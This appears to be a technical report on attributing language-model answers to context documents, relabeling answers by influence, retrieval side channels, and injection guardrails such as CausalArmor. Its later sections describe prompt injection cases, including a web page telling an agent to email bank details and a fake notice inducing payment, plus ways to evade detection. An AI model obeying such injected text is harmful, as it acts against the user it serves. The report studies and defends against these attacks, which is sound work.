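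Something similar may explain the results on two-step questions. One question asked for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. One document named the actor, another gave the actor's salary, and every method scored the salary document higher. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underestimate the document that identifies the most popular actor. But the salary document also names the actor, so a model could reasonably guess the answer from it alone. Equal scores would be correct only if neither document helped without the other.

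### One score for a whole answer

ContextCite did much worse in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, which used 200 search questions with five passages each. The paper measured "faithfulness" by gradually hiding the context, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. If the ranking is good, the model's output changes early in the first case and late in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves that plot this change, and a random ranking scores about zero.

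Exact Shapley values scored 0.72, and KernelSHAP scored 0.65 to 0.72 depending on the number of runs. ContextCite scored 0.38. MIRAGE, which looks for answer tokens whose probabilities change when documents are missing, scored 0.25.

The test evaluates the scores for each output token separately. The Shapley-based methods produce separate scores for each token, but the researchers treated ContextCite and MIRAGE as giving each document one score for the whole answer and applied that score to every token.

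Suppose an assistant answers, "Claims are due within 30 days, and receipts must be originals." The deadline comes from the staff handbook and the rule about receipts from a web page. The two documents might deserve equal scores for the whole answer, but only the handbook matters for the token "30". Copying the equal scores to every token would give each token the wrong scores.

The paper attributes the gap to this missing detail, so its figures are poor evidence that ContextCite is half as accurate at scoring a whole answer. When Nematov and colleagues tested the methods on whole answers, ContextCite nearly matched KernelSHAP. ContextCite can also score a selected part of an answer, so a fairer comparison would have run it on each token.

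The detail does matter when a decision depends on one part of a completion. In a payment, for example, the account number may come from a stranger's web page and everything else from the user. A single score for the whole tool call could make the page look less important than it was.

The same study shows that scores can improve on one check without improving on another. Averaging many KernelSHAP fits brought the scores significantly closer to exact Shapley values, but their faithfulness stayed about the same.

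### Evidence that appears more than once

Removing documents one at a time gives low scores to those that repeat each other, as the travel-claims example showed. How often this causes errors depends on how common repetition is.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question appears in more than one place. They used two benchmarks of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. A language model searched the documents for copies, and two people independently checked a sample. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact restatement of a required fact outside the location that the benchmark's annotators had marked. In the other, which supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, 28% had an unmarked candidate that supplied a required fact by itself. Correcting for missed copies would raise both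 rates to roughly a third, but this correction is based on only 15 questions per benchmark. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 54% of questions had one.

The researchers then tested cases where a model can see both the marked location and a copy. They gave four models six pages at a time and covered either the marked location alone or every known copy.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with marked location covered | Still correct with all copies covered |
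|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Covering the marked location did not affect 41% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, but covering all copies made those same answers wrong. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models.

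On these figures, one-at-a-time removal would mislead for roughly 10% of correct answers if the whole document is in the prompt, because about a fifth of questions have a copy and about half of those answers would pass the test wrongly. The figure would be nearer 5% for retrieved pages, because when the copy was on another page, a keyword search returned both pages among its top five about half the time.

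ContextCite didn't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues ran it with 128 ablations on the text-only model. When copies were added, the average rank of the best-placed block of marked text fell from 2.7 to 13, and the block got about a third of the score. All the copies together got about as much as a single source would have, so the method detected the influence but divided it among them. A system that checked each copy against a fixed cutoff could still clear them all.

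#### Removing two passages together

*CUE-R* (2026) measured the same effect in retrieved text, in a smaller experiment on 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages. The experiment removed two passages, first separately and then together, and measured the drop in F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205, and removing the other lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the two separate drops combined.

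In 7 of the 51 cases (13.7%), removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. *CUE-R* describes these passages as complementary and jointly necessary. In this report's terms they are redundant, because the model could answer with either one missing. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%.

#### Why benchmarks can hide the problem

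Chen and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Shapley values on a question about a drug dose. Two sentences in the context stated the new dose, and two others named the official who issued it. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as its score for a sentence on hallway lighting. Shapley values gave them 0.5 to 0.8. The researchers designed this example to be hard for leave-one-out. The scores also came from a small network trained to recognize useful sentences, so they don't measure influence on a language model.

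Shapley values and leave-one-out performed almost equally well on ordinary benchmarks. On one dataset, the probability of ranking a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one was 0.784 for Shapley values and 0.779 for leave-one-out. On another, it was 0.773 for both. A good average therefore doesn't show that a method can handle duplicates, since duplicates may just be rare in the dataset.

Sengupta and colleagues proposed RISE, the measure that gives exact duplicates a score of zero, and stress-tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They repeated instructions or added overlapping passages and kept only the cases in which the output stayed the same. On one metric, which tracked how much credit the duplicates shared (lower is better), attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and removal 0.73. RISE scored 0.06 to 0.10 in other results in the same paper, so it's unclear how well it performs.

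RISE and one-at-a-time removal gave identical average results in a test with overlapping passages, so the test provides no evidence that RISE is better. The measure of shared credit also does little to help with access decisions, because giving duplicates no credit can hide that the answer depends on them.

#### Copies and independent sources

Documents that state the same fact are not always interchangeable. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave models one to five documents that each supported the answer. Exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but adding documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. This suggests that leave-one-out will measure almost no effect from an exact copy but may measure some effect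 from an independently written document that repeats the same fact. The study measured the correctness of answers, so it gives no direct evidence about the size of influence scores.

### Other sources of error

#### The model already knows the answer

If a model learned the travel policy in training, removing the handbook may barely change its answer. A low influence score for the handbook is then correct, but a researcher who assumes that every document supporting the answer also influenced it will count the score as an error.

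Prior knowledge can also make average effects look smaller. Ross and colleagues note that the model in the *CUE-R* study answered about 20% of questions correctly with no documents. Their own study used fictional events to avoid this, and their models answered only 1% to 3% of questions correctly without documents. Tests on fictional facts give clearer evidence about a method, but the results may not carry over to questions that the model can partly answer from memory.

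#### The shortened prompt is unusual

Removing text can leave a prompt unlike anything the model would normally receive, and the answer may change for that reason alone. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) controls for this by removing either the supporting passages or irrelevant passages of similar length from questions in three datasets. Removing support lowered F1 by 0.24 to 0.62, while removing irrelevant text changed it by at most 0.063 and usually raised it slightly.

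Gaps are therefore unlikely to explain the large drops. But a change of 0.06 could hide a small real effect, and an average near zero can include both answers that improved and answers that got worse. Gaps are a greater risk for methods that delete random sentences, since the remaining text may refer to deleted text. Removing whole retrieved documents leaves a prompt the retriever could have produced anyway.

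#### Order matters

Removing a document also moves the later ones closer to the start of the prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* shuffled ten documents and found that their influence depended on their content, with little sign of position bias. But the documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, and the researchers warn that longer ones may behave differently. Nematov and colleagues' near-duplicates show that when documents are almost the same, order can still decide which has more influence.

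The estimates also depend on how the prompt is written. Sengupta and colleagues compared rankings before and after they duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of a prompt. The rank correlation was 0.81 for one-at-a-time removal and 0.68 for attention.

#### Repeated runs give different results

When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers in one group switched between right and wrong. A method that generates new answers after each removal will count some of these switches as influence. Scoring a fixed completion avoids this randomness, but if a method samples subsets of the context, its estimates still depend on which subsets it draws. In the same study, ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations.

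### Finding the top document is easier than clearing the others

Suppose the handbook scores 0.60 and no other document scores above 0.10. An error of 0.05 in every score wouldn't change which document comes first. But if the memo scores 0.02, the same error could mean its true influence is 0.07, which may be too much to ignore.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much this matters for sampled Shapley values. Let $n$ be the number of documents and $M$ the number of random orders, and suppose each subset's value lies between 0 and $B$. Leaving out a term for the error of their small network, every estimate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

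$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the exact value. If the values are probabilities, then $B = 1$. With ten documents and 95% confidence, 192 orders are enough to identify the top document when it leads the next one by 0.5. Guaranteeing that every score is within 0.05 takes about 4,800 orders. Scoring all 1,024 subsets would be cheaper and would remove the sampling error altogether. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller, but a system that clears a document because of its low score needs some limit on the error.

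A document can affect the answer even if its exact Shapley value is near zero. If it makes the answer more likely alongside some documents and less likely alongside others, those contributions can cancel out.

Measured scores also don't clearly separate unimportant documents from the rest. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment*, the scores of documents that seemed unimportant formed a rough bell curve. With ten documents in the prompt, these documents each had an average of 5% of the total positive influence, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A restricted document responsible for 10% of the influence would be only half a standard deviation above that average.

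To test whether low scores are reliable, researchers would have to remove documents that a method had cleared and count how often the answer changed. The faithfulness test comes closest, because one of its two curves starts with the lowest-ranked text, but it combines both ends of the ranking into one number. The samples would also have to be larger. Researchers would need to check about 300 cleared documents and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared documents mattered.

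A system that knows which documents are restricted can avoid most of these errors by removing all of those documents at once, but it must also remove any copies of their content elsewhere in the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues covered facts that seemed to appear in only one place, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 19 correct answers that it could not give without the document. In 14 of those cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere on the pages. An agent's prompt could contain a similar leftover, such as a sentence from a restricted memo that the agent quoted in an earlier message.

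## Can an answer be given a more permissive label if a document had little influence?

An answer can safely be given a more permissive label if the model generates it again without the documents that label excludes. Siddiqui and colleagues first check how likely the original answer is given only the documents the more permissive label allows. If it is likely enough, the system discards it, runs the model again on those documents alone, and returns the new answer with the new label. The system uses the influence estimate only to choose the label, and relies on the second run to keep the excluded documents out of the text.

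### A tolerance for lost probability

The test uses perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average of the token probabilities. For a completion $y$ of $n$ tokens and a set of documents $S$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, S) = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, S, y_{<i})\Bigr)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

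Let $L$ be the strict label of the full context $C$, and let $L'$ be a more permissive label. Write $C_{L'}$ for the documents in $C$ whose labels are at or below $L'$. Siddiqui and colleagues call $L'$ λ-similar to $L$ if

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{L'}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda$$

They state this as a limit on utility, which they define as negative perplexity. Utility may fall by at most λ, which the operator chooses.

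Suppose λ is 0.2 and an answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.9 when all the documents are in the prompt. The table shows two possible results of removing the untrusted documents.

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of each token | Perplexity | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 1.11 | | |
| Trusted only, case A | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.07 | Passes |
| Trusted only, case B | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.89 | Fails |

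Because perplexity is an average over tokens, the test allows a larger relative drop in total probability for longer answers. With λ = 0.2, the largest allowed rise in perplexity here cuts the total probability of the four-token answer from 0.66 to 0.34, or about half. The same rise would make a 100-token answer about 15 million times less likely.

The average can also obscure a large effect on a single important token. Suppose a 50-token answer includes the figure "30", and every token has probability 0.9. If removing the web page lowers the probability of "30" to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the perplexity rises by only 0.10 and the answer passes, although without the page the model would almost certainly have given a different figure.

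The same λ is stricter when the model already gave the answer's tokens low probability. A rise in perplexity from 1.11 to 1.31 lets the average token lose 15% of its probability, while a rise from 5.0 to 5.2 lets it lose only 4%. This fits the test results, where the best λ was much higher for questions about news articles than about short records. Accuracy was very sensitive to λ, so an operator would need labeled examples from their own documents to set it well.

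### Searching through the labels

The search tests labels instead of every subset of the documents. It starts at the strict label and works down the lattice. For the travel-claims answer, the steps are:

1. Score the original answer with the handbook, the web page and the memo in the prompt.
2. Try (trusted, confidential), which removes the web page. If the perplexity rises by more than λ, abandon this branch.
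3. Otherwise, try the label below it, (trusted, public), which leaves only the handbook. If the answer passes, record this label, since no label is lower.
4. Go back to the top and try (untrusted, public), which removes only the memo. The label below it is again (trusted, public).

If the handbook alone supports the answer, the search returns the label (trusted, public). This takes four scoring runs if the system stores earlier results. The search makes every comparison against the full context, so small losses cannot build up unnoticed across steps.

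The search can also return more than one label. Suppose the handbook doesn't give the deadline but the memo and the web page both do. The answer passes at (trusted, confidential) because of the memo and at (untrusted, public) because of the web page, but it fails at (trusted, public). Siddiqui and colleagues leave the choice of label to the application. The manager would need (untrusted, public) to post the answer in a staff channel and (trusted, confidential) to let an agent act on it.

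#### The monotonicity assumption

When a label fails, the search skips everything below it. This is correct if adding documents never makes the answer less likely:

$$S \subseteq S' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, S) \ge \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, S')$$

Under this assumption, Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds all the lowest λ-similar labels. They acknowledge that real models violate the assumption, because irrelevant or misleading text can distract a model.

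For example, suppose the labels are ranked from public to internal to confidential. The public handbook gives a deadline of 30 days, an outdated internal guide gives 60, and a confidential memo tells staff to ignore the guide. With only the memo removed, the model is uncertain whether the deadline is 30 or 60 days, so the label "internal" fails and the search stops before testing the handbook alone, which would have supported the answer. This kind of error makes the label too strict, which is inconvenient but safe.

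#### The worst case

The number of runs depends on how many labels the documents can produce. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the search needs one extra scoring run. If each of 14 documents has its own unrelated label, there are 16,384 combinations, and testing them all at one run per second would take about four and a half hours. In practice the search skips many of them, and most organizations have few labels. Lists of permitted readers are more of a problem, since almost every document could have a different list.

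Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, the k-nearest-neighbor language model, which keeps the documents out of the prompt. The system looks up passages similar to the text so far, turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution, and mixes this with the model's own prediction. Removing a document changes only the lookup, so each question takes only one extra model call.

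### How often it chose the right label

The tests used the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. As a baseline, the researchers used introspection, which means asking the model which documents had influenced its answer.

One test used made-up records of people's social security numbers and birth dates, with some facts repeated across documents. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the search had to find every minimal combination that could supply the answer. For example, a question about two people might be answerable from documents A, B and C, or from just A and D. With either model, the search found exactly the right combinations for 55 of 64 questions (86%). That result includes an extra step that uses Shapley values to discard labels that contribute little; without it, the figure was 81%.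 The nearest-neighbor version was right on 53% to 58% of questions. Introspection was right on 1 of 63 questions with the smaller model and 8 of 63 with the larger one, though the researchers note that better prompts might have helped.

The second dataset had 240 pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted, on similar topics. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions and answers about them. For 647 of the questions, the strict rule would label the answer untrusted even though the trusted article was enough to answer the question.

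The third dataset consisted of 40 handwritten conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. A better label was possible in 20 of them. λ was 0.2 for this test.

| Test | Model size | Share of improvable labels improved | Share of improvements that dropped a needed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all relevant articles supplied | 7B | 57% | 23% |
| News, all relevant articles supplied | 70B | 39% | 19% |
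| News, ordinary retriever | 7B | 50% | 30% |
| News, ordinary retriever | 70B | 40% | 26% |
| Agent conversations | 7B | 85% | 6% |
| Agent conversations | 70B | 95% | 10% |
| Agent conversations, introspection | 7B | 45% | 0% |
| Agent conversations, introspection | 70B | 80% | 11% |

The agent results are the most encouraging but also the least certain. The 85% improvement rate is based on only 20 conversations, 17 of which improved, so the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. When the researchers scored a reference answer instead of the model's own, both models got every label right, so the errors came from conversations that the model had answered poorly. The tests on records and news articles scored only reference answers, which probably makes those results look better than they would be in use.

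The news results look weaker when compared with the strict rule. The strict label was correct for 2,818 of the 3,465 questions (81%), while the search with the 7-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right label for 75%. The 75% is also hard to reconcile with the 23% in the table. If both cover the same questions, the search must have gone wrong on about 600 questions where the strict label was correct, but the 23% implies only about 110 dropped labels.

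Siddiqui and colleagues also checked whether the second run made the answers in the agent conversations worse. They used ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. When a better label was possible, the second run changed the score by less than 0.03. When no better label was possible, using only the trusted documents lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.34. Like BLEU, ROUGE-L would barely change if a number in the answer changed.

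#### Later work

Siddiqui and colleagues published the method in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025, and their January 2026 revision still reports results only for Llama 2. There seems to be no published replication with newer models. The closest evidence is probably the GPT-4o test of RTBAS, which also regenerates its answers.

Other systems have mostly kept the strict rule. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that could support influence-based labels but doesn't use them, although six of its authors also worked on the Llama 2 study. *Flowsh* labels every file that a command creates or changes with the join of all the command's input labels, whether or not those inputs affected the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes propagating labels through language models as an open problem. It proposes "fuzzy" labels that would record how much information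 an output carries about each input, but a system would still need a rule for how much information is acceptable.

### Why the original answer has to go

As with RTBAS, a wrong estimate can make the new answer worse, but the removed documents cannot have supplied any of its words. This holds even if one of them contains a prompt injection. The injected text may mislead the search, but it isn't in the prompt when the model writes the final answer.

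If the system kept the original answer and changed only the label, every dropped label would become a violation. In the news test with the smaller model, 23% of the improved labels would have marked an answer as trusted even though the answer needed the untrusted article. With an ordinary retriever, 30% would have.

An answer can correctly pass the test and still carry information from the documents it supposedly didn't need. If λ allows a 100-token answer to be 15 million times as likely with the memo as without it, the wording could reveal a good deal about the memo to someone who knows how the model usually writes. Setting λ to zero would not solve this, because the test compares the answer's likelihood only with and without the memo, not across different versions of the memo.

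The new run must exclude the memo and anything derived from it, including stored computations. Siddiqui and colleagues treat earlier model outputs as documents with their own labels, so the run must also leave out any previous answer that drew on the memo. To save time, they suggest sorting the documents by label, with the most restricted last, so that the system can reuse the model's internal values for the documents that remain. If the memo came before the handbook, the stored values for the handbook would already contain information from the memo.

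Labels also have to be correct before the search begins. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabeled documents the most restrictive label, which is the opposite of the default in Microsoft's module. They also point out that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted one by repeating it. If a university's IT department confirms a command from an outside website, the search can drop the website and label the answer trusted. This is reasonable if someone has checked the command, but the search would do the same if the department's newsletter had copied the text automatically.

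If the system knows in advance who will read the answer, it can skip the search and retrieve only suitable documents. The search is most useful when nobody knows yet who the readers will be. For example, people often forward emails beyond the original recipients, and some systems store answers and reuse them when other users ask questions.

### What the choice of label reveals

Siddiqui and colleagues state that the new answer depends only on documents at or below the chosen label. This holds once the label and the permitted documents are fixed. But the system chooses the label after reading everything, so the full result has two parts:

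$$\Pr(L', y' \mid x, C) = \Pr(L' \mid x, C)\; p(y' \mid x, C_{L'})$$

Here $y'$ is the new answer. The right-hand factor excludes the restricted documents, but $\Pr(L' \mid x, C)$ still includes them. A reader who learns which label the system chose, or just whether an answer appeared, can therefore learn something about those documents.

Suppose an assistant posts answers in a staff channel only if they are labeled public. If the closure memo doesn't affect travel claims, the question about the deadline gets a public answer 90% of the time. If the memo sets a special deadline for the closing office, the original answer draws on the memo, and a public answer appears only 20% of the time. An employee who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely asks the question and sees no answer. The missing answer raises the probability that the memo sets a special deadline from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8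 + 0.1), or about 89%.

This problem predates language models. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) describes how labels that change while a program runs can become a covert channel. In the paper's example, a program marks a variable as secret only if a secret value is true. Any program that can read the variable's label can then learn the secret value.

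*Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, makes a related distinction between the content of a message and its presence. Whether someone visited a health website can be sensitive even if no one sees what they read there. In the travel example, the content of the public answer is harmless, but whether the answer appears depends on the memo.

#### Labeling the decision

One remedy treats the label as data that needs its own label. Buiras and colleagues attach a "label on the label", which limits when a program may change the original label. They also discuss no-sensitive-upgrade, a policy that stops a program from raising a public variable's label in code it reached because of a secret.

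*SPA* (2026), a defense for agents that write a plan before acting, applies a similar idea to decisions. If a step $s$ uses variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $\sqcup$ is the join, $\lambda(x_j)$ is the label of a variable, and $pc$ is the label of the data that determined whether the step would run. (This λ has nothing to do with the tolerance above.) A step that runs only because of something in a secret document is therefore secret, even if it uses only public data.

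These rules are sound, but they would defeat the purpose of relabeling. The search reads every document, so the decision to label the answer public itself has the strict label. Releasing the answer to the public would reveal that decision, and under *SPA*'s rule the answer would then return to (untrusted, confidential). Any influence-based relabeling that outsiders can observe is therefore a deliberate release of some information about the restricted documents.

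The amount of information the label leaks may be acceptable. With two possible labels, each question reveals at most one bit, and Garby and colleagues note that most information-flow mechanisms tolerate at least that much per run. Repeated questions can reveal more. In CaMeL, whether the security policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, and Garby and colleagues describe how an untracked retry loop could use this to leak the whole secret, one bit at a time. A system that relabels answers should therefore limit how often someone without clearance can make it search the restricted documents.

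Changing only the integrity label avoids the secrecy problem. If the travel answer goes from (untrusted, confidential) to (trusted, confidential), everyone who can see it may also read the memo, so they learn nothing from the choice of label that they couldn't find out directly. Reclassifying integrity provably preserves the confidentiality guarantee in Garby and colleagues' language for agents. Whoever wrote the web page may still affect whether a trusted answer appears, for example by adding distracting text, but can't influence its wording if the permitted documents stay the same.

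### One run for every label

Secure multi-execution removes the leak by publishing an answer at every level, whatever the restricted documents contain. Devriese and Piessens proposed it for ordinary programs in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). The system runs the program once per security level. Each run receives the real inputs at or below its level, with default values in place of the others, and may send output only to channels at its own level.

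With two levels, the assistant runs twice. In the public run, it reads the handbook and the web page and always answers in the staff channel. In the confidential run, it also reads the memo and answers the manager. If the memo sets a special deadline, only the answer to the manager changes, so employees learn nothing about the memo from the public answer.

Devriese and Piessens proved, for a simple deterministic language, that every program run this way is secure, even against someone who measures how long it takes or notices that it never finishes. They also proved that if the original program was already secure by that standard, each output channel carries the same results as before, as long as the program finishes. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that all known methods of securing programs without false alarms rely on multi-execution. It also notes that no analysis, before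 or during a run, can detect every violation precisely.

To prevent timing leaks, the runs must be ordered so that a public run never waits for a confidential one. In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the model first answers from all the documents, and the system then searches the labels before it produces a public answer. A long confidential answer could therefore visibly delay the public one.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe their method as related to multi-execution, since both run the model on the documents for a given level. Unlike multi-execution, their system compares the results and releases an answer at a permissive level only if it is close enough to the original. This comparison protects readers from a poor answer, but it also causes the leak.

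Without the comparison, readers may get a worse answer without knowing it, which Rafnsson and Sabelfeld call silent failure. In the travel example, employees at the closing office would read "30 days" in the staff channel although the memo gives them 14, and the system could not warn them without revealing that the memo matters. It could still warn the manager, who is allowed to read every document involved. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld detect attacks by comparing the outputs of different runs, and an assistant could similarly use the λ-similarity test to check whether the public answer agrees with the full one, then report the result only to the manager.

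Two runs of a language model can differ by chance even if the memo has no effect, so a difference between the answers means little unless both runs use the same random choices. Comparing runs also takes more compute than scoring, because each level needs a full generation. This is practical for two or four levels but not for 16,384, so a system with many labels would run only the levels at which someone is waiting for an answer.

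### When restricted documents affect what the model retrieves

Regeneration removes the restricted documents from the prompt, but they may already have affected which permitted documents it includes. Suppose the retriever returns the three best matches from the whole collection. The collection contains the current handbook, with a 30-day deadline, and an archived one, with a 60-day deadline. Both have a trusted label, and the archived handbook ranks slightly higher. When both are in the prompt, the model can identify the current one and answers "30 days".

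Suppose a stranger publishes two web pages about travel claims that rank above both handbooks. The retriever returns the two pages and the archived handbook, but not the current one. The system removes the pages, and the model answers "60 days" from the archived handbook. The answer is labeled "trusted" and comes entirely from a trusted document, but it is wrong, and it would have been correct if the stranger had published nothing.

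The same mechanism can leak secrets. If several confidential memos discuss travel, they may displace public documents, and a reader could notice that the public answer has become worse. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG systems, says that systems commonly fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterward. It cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which this pattern exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. This suggests that restricted documents often compete with permitted ones for places in the prompt.

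#### Ranking scores

A restricted document can also change the order of the other results without appearing among them. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes several such leaks in Engram, a memory system for agents. In one test, Alice had four notes, including one that mentioned a project called Apollo and another that mentioned a project called Beta. Bob had 20 private notes about Apollo. When Alice searched, the system looked at the best matches from everyone's notes, found that "Apollo" was common, and added it to her query, which moved her Apollo note up one place. When Bob's notes were about Beta instead, her Beta note moved up, so the order of her results revealed what his notes were about.

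Another leak came from word statistics, because Engram ignored names that were too common in the collection. "Apollo" appeared in one of Alice's four notes, which gave it a rarity of 0.75, above the cutoff of 0.5. After Bob added 50 notes about Apollo, its rarity fell to about 0.06 and Engram ignored it. The developers fixed both problems by checking permissions before these steps, so that each user's searches and statistics drew only on notes that user could read.

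Conventional search engines have the same weakness. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed on services including GitHub that relevance scores can reveal words in other users' private documents, even when the service correctly hides the documents. They proposed computing the scores from public word statistics instead. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), Espiritu and Cash recovered whole database records and approximate document text. They conclude that filtering results after a search over all the data is fundamentally flawed if users can make complex queries.

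#### Searching again

To close this gap, the system has to repeat the search for each label it considers, using only the documents that label allows. It should then score the original answer with the new documents instead of what remains of the first set. In the example, a search of trusted documents would return both handbooks, and the model would again answer "30 days". Repeating the search may also produce more permissive labels, because permitted documents replace the restricted ones in the results.

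The overhead depends on how the system organizes its index. *Curator* (2024) compares a separate index for each customer of a shared database with a single index that checks permissions. Separate indexes duplicate shared documents. In the paper's data, about ten customers had access to the average item, so separate indexes would hold about ten copies of it. Separating documents by label can take less storage than separating them by reader. With four labels, a system can keep four indexes with no duplicates and search only those at or below the label it needs. Keyword scores depend on word statistics, so when the system merges the results, it must exclude statistics from the restricted indexes.

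A second search isn't enough for agents, because the model writes its own queries. Suppose an agent reads the closure memo, searches for "travel claims Leeds office", and finds a public page about that office. It found the page only because the memo named Leeds. Removing the memo and regenerating from the remaining documents would leave the page, and so a trace of the memo, in the prompt. The system would have to go back to before the agent first read the memo and repeat every later step without it, and some of those steps may have sent emails or changed files.

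## Can influence decide whether an agent may act?

Regenerating an email doesn't help once an agent has sent it, so a system that relies on influence has to measure it before the agent acts. Several guardrails (programs that check an agent's proposed tool calls) now do this for privileged actions, which are calls with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending, paying or deleting.

The guardrails try to detect prompt injection by comparing how much the user's request and untrusted text each influence an action. Normally an agent sends a message or makes a payment because the user asked it to. After a successful injection, it does so because of text in an email or a web page, and the user's request hardly matters. But untrusted text also strongly influences ordinary work. If a manager asks an assistant to pay a supplier, the account number may come from the supplier's invoice, and the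 assistant couldn't make the payment without it.

### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, make the comparison with leave-one-out scores. Let $Y$ be the agent's output at the current step, including the proposed call and any reasoning before it, and let $|Y|$ be its length in tokens. The system computes a score for the user's request, $U$, and for each untrusted span, $S$, which in their implementation is one tool result. With $X$ standing for either, the score is

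$$\bar{\Delta}_X = \frac{\log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

The system flags a span if $\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$, where the operator chooses the margin $\tau$. At the default of zero, it flags any span with more influence than the user's request. Raising $\tau$ makes it flag more spans, and eventually all of them.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to submit a travel claim, and the output is 20 tokens long. Removing the request lowers the output's log-probability by 20, and removing a web page about expenses lowers it by 4. Dividing by the number of tokens gives scores of 1.0 for the request and 0.2 for the page, so the system allows the call. Now suppose the page contains an instruction to email the manager's bank details to a stranger, and the assistant proposes that email in a separate 20-token output. Removing the request might lower the log-probability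 by only 1, and removing the page might lower it by 24. The scores are then 0.05 for the request and 1.2 for the page, and the system flags the page.

Dividing by length gives $\tau$ the same meaning for short and long outputs. It has no effect when $\tau = 0$, because it divides both sides of the comparison by the same number.

A flag doesn't block the action. Instead, the system does the following:

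1. A second language model rewrites each flagged span. It receives the user's request and the name of the proposed tool, with instructions to remove commands and keep the relevant facts.
2. The system replaces all the agent's reasoning after the first flagged span with a placeholder.
3. The agent chooses an action again from the cleaned context, and the system carries it out without scoring it.

The second step is there because the agent's earlier reasoning can carry an attack forward. In one test, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announced a rent increase of 100. An attacker had added a claim that the notice was only a preview and that the agent had to send a payment to see the rest. After the notice was cleaned, the agent still sent the money because it had already reasoned that the payment was necessary. When that reasoning was also removed,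 it updated the rent instead. Across all the tests, leaving out this step raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Scoring takes one run with the full context, one without the user's request, and one for each span with that span removed. Kim and colleagues send these runs as a single batch to a proxy model, Gemma 3 12B. Because spans are removed only one at a time, an attacker might avoid detection by splitting an instruction across several spans.

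#### Results

On AgentDojo, the researchers used the benchmark's standard attack and two new ones, one disguised as a preview notice and the other as an error message. The table compares CausalArmor with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean every tool result. The last column gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

| Agent's model | Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Relative time on ordinary tasks | Attack success |
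|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.3% |
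| Gemini 3 Pro | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

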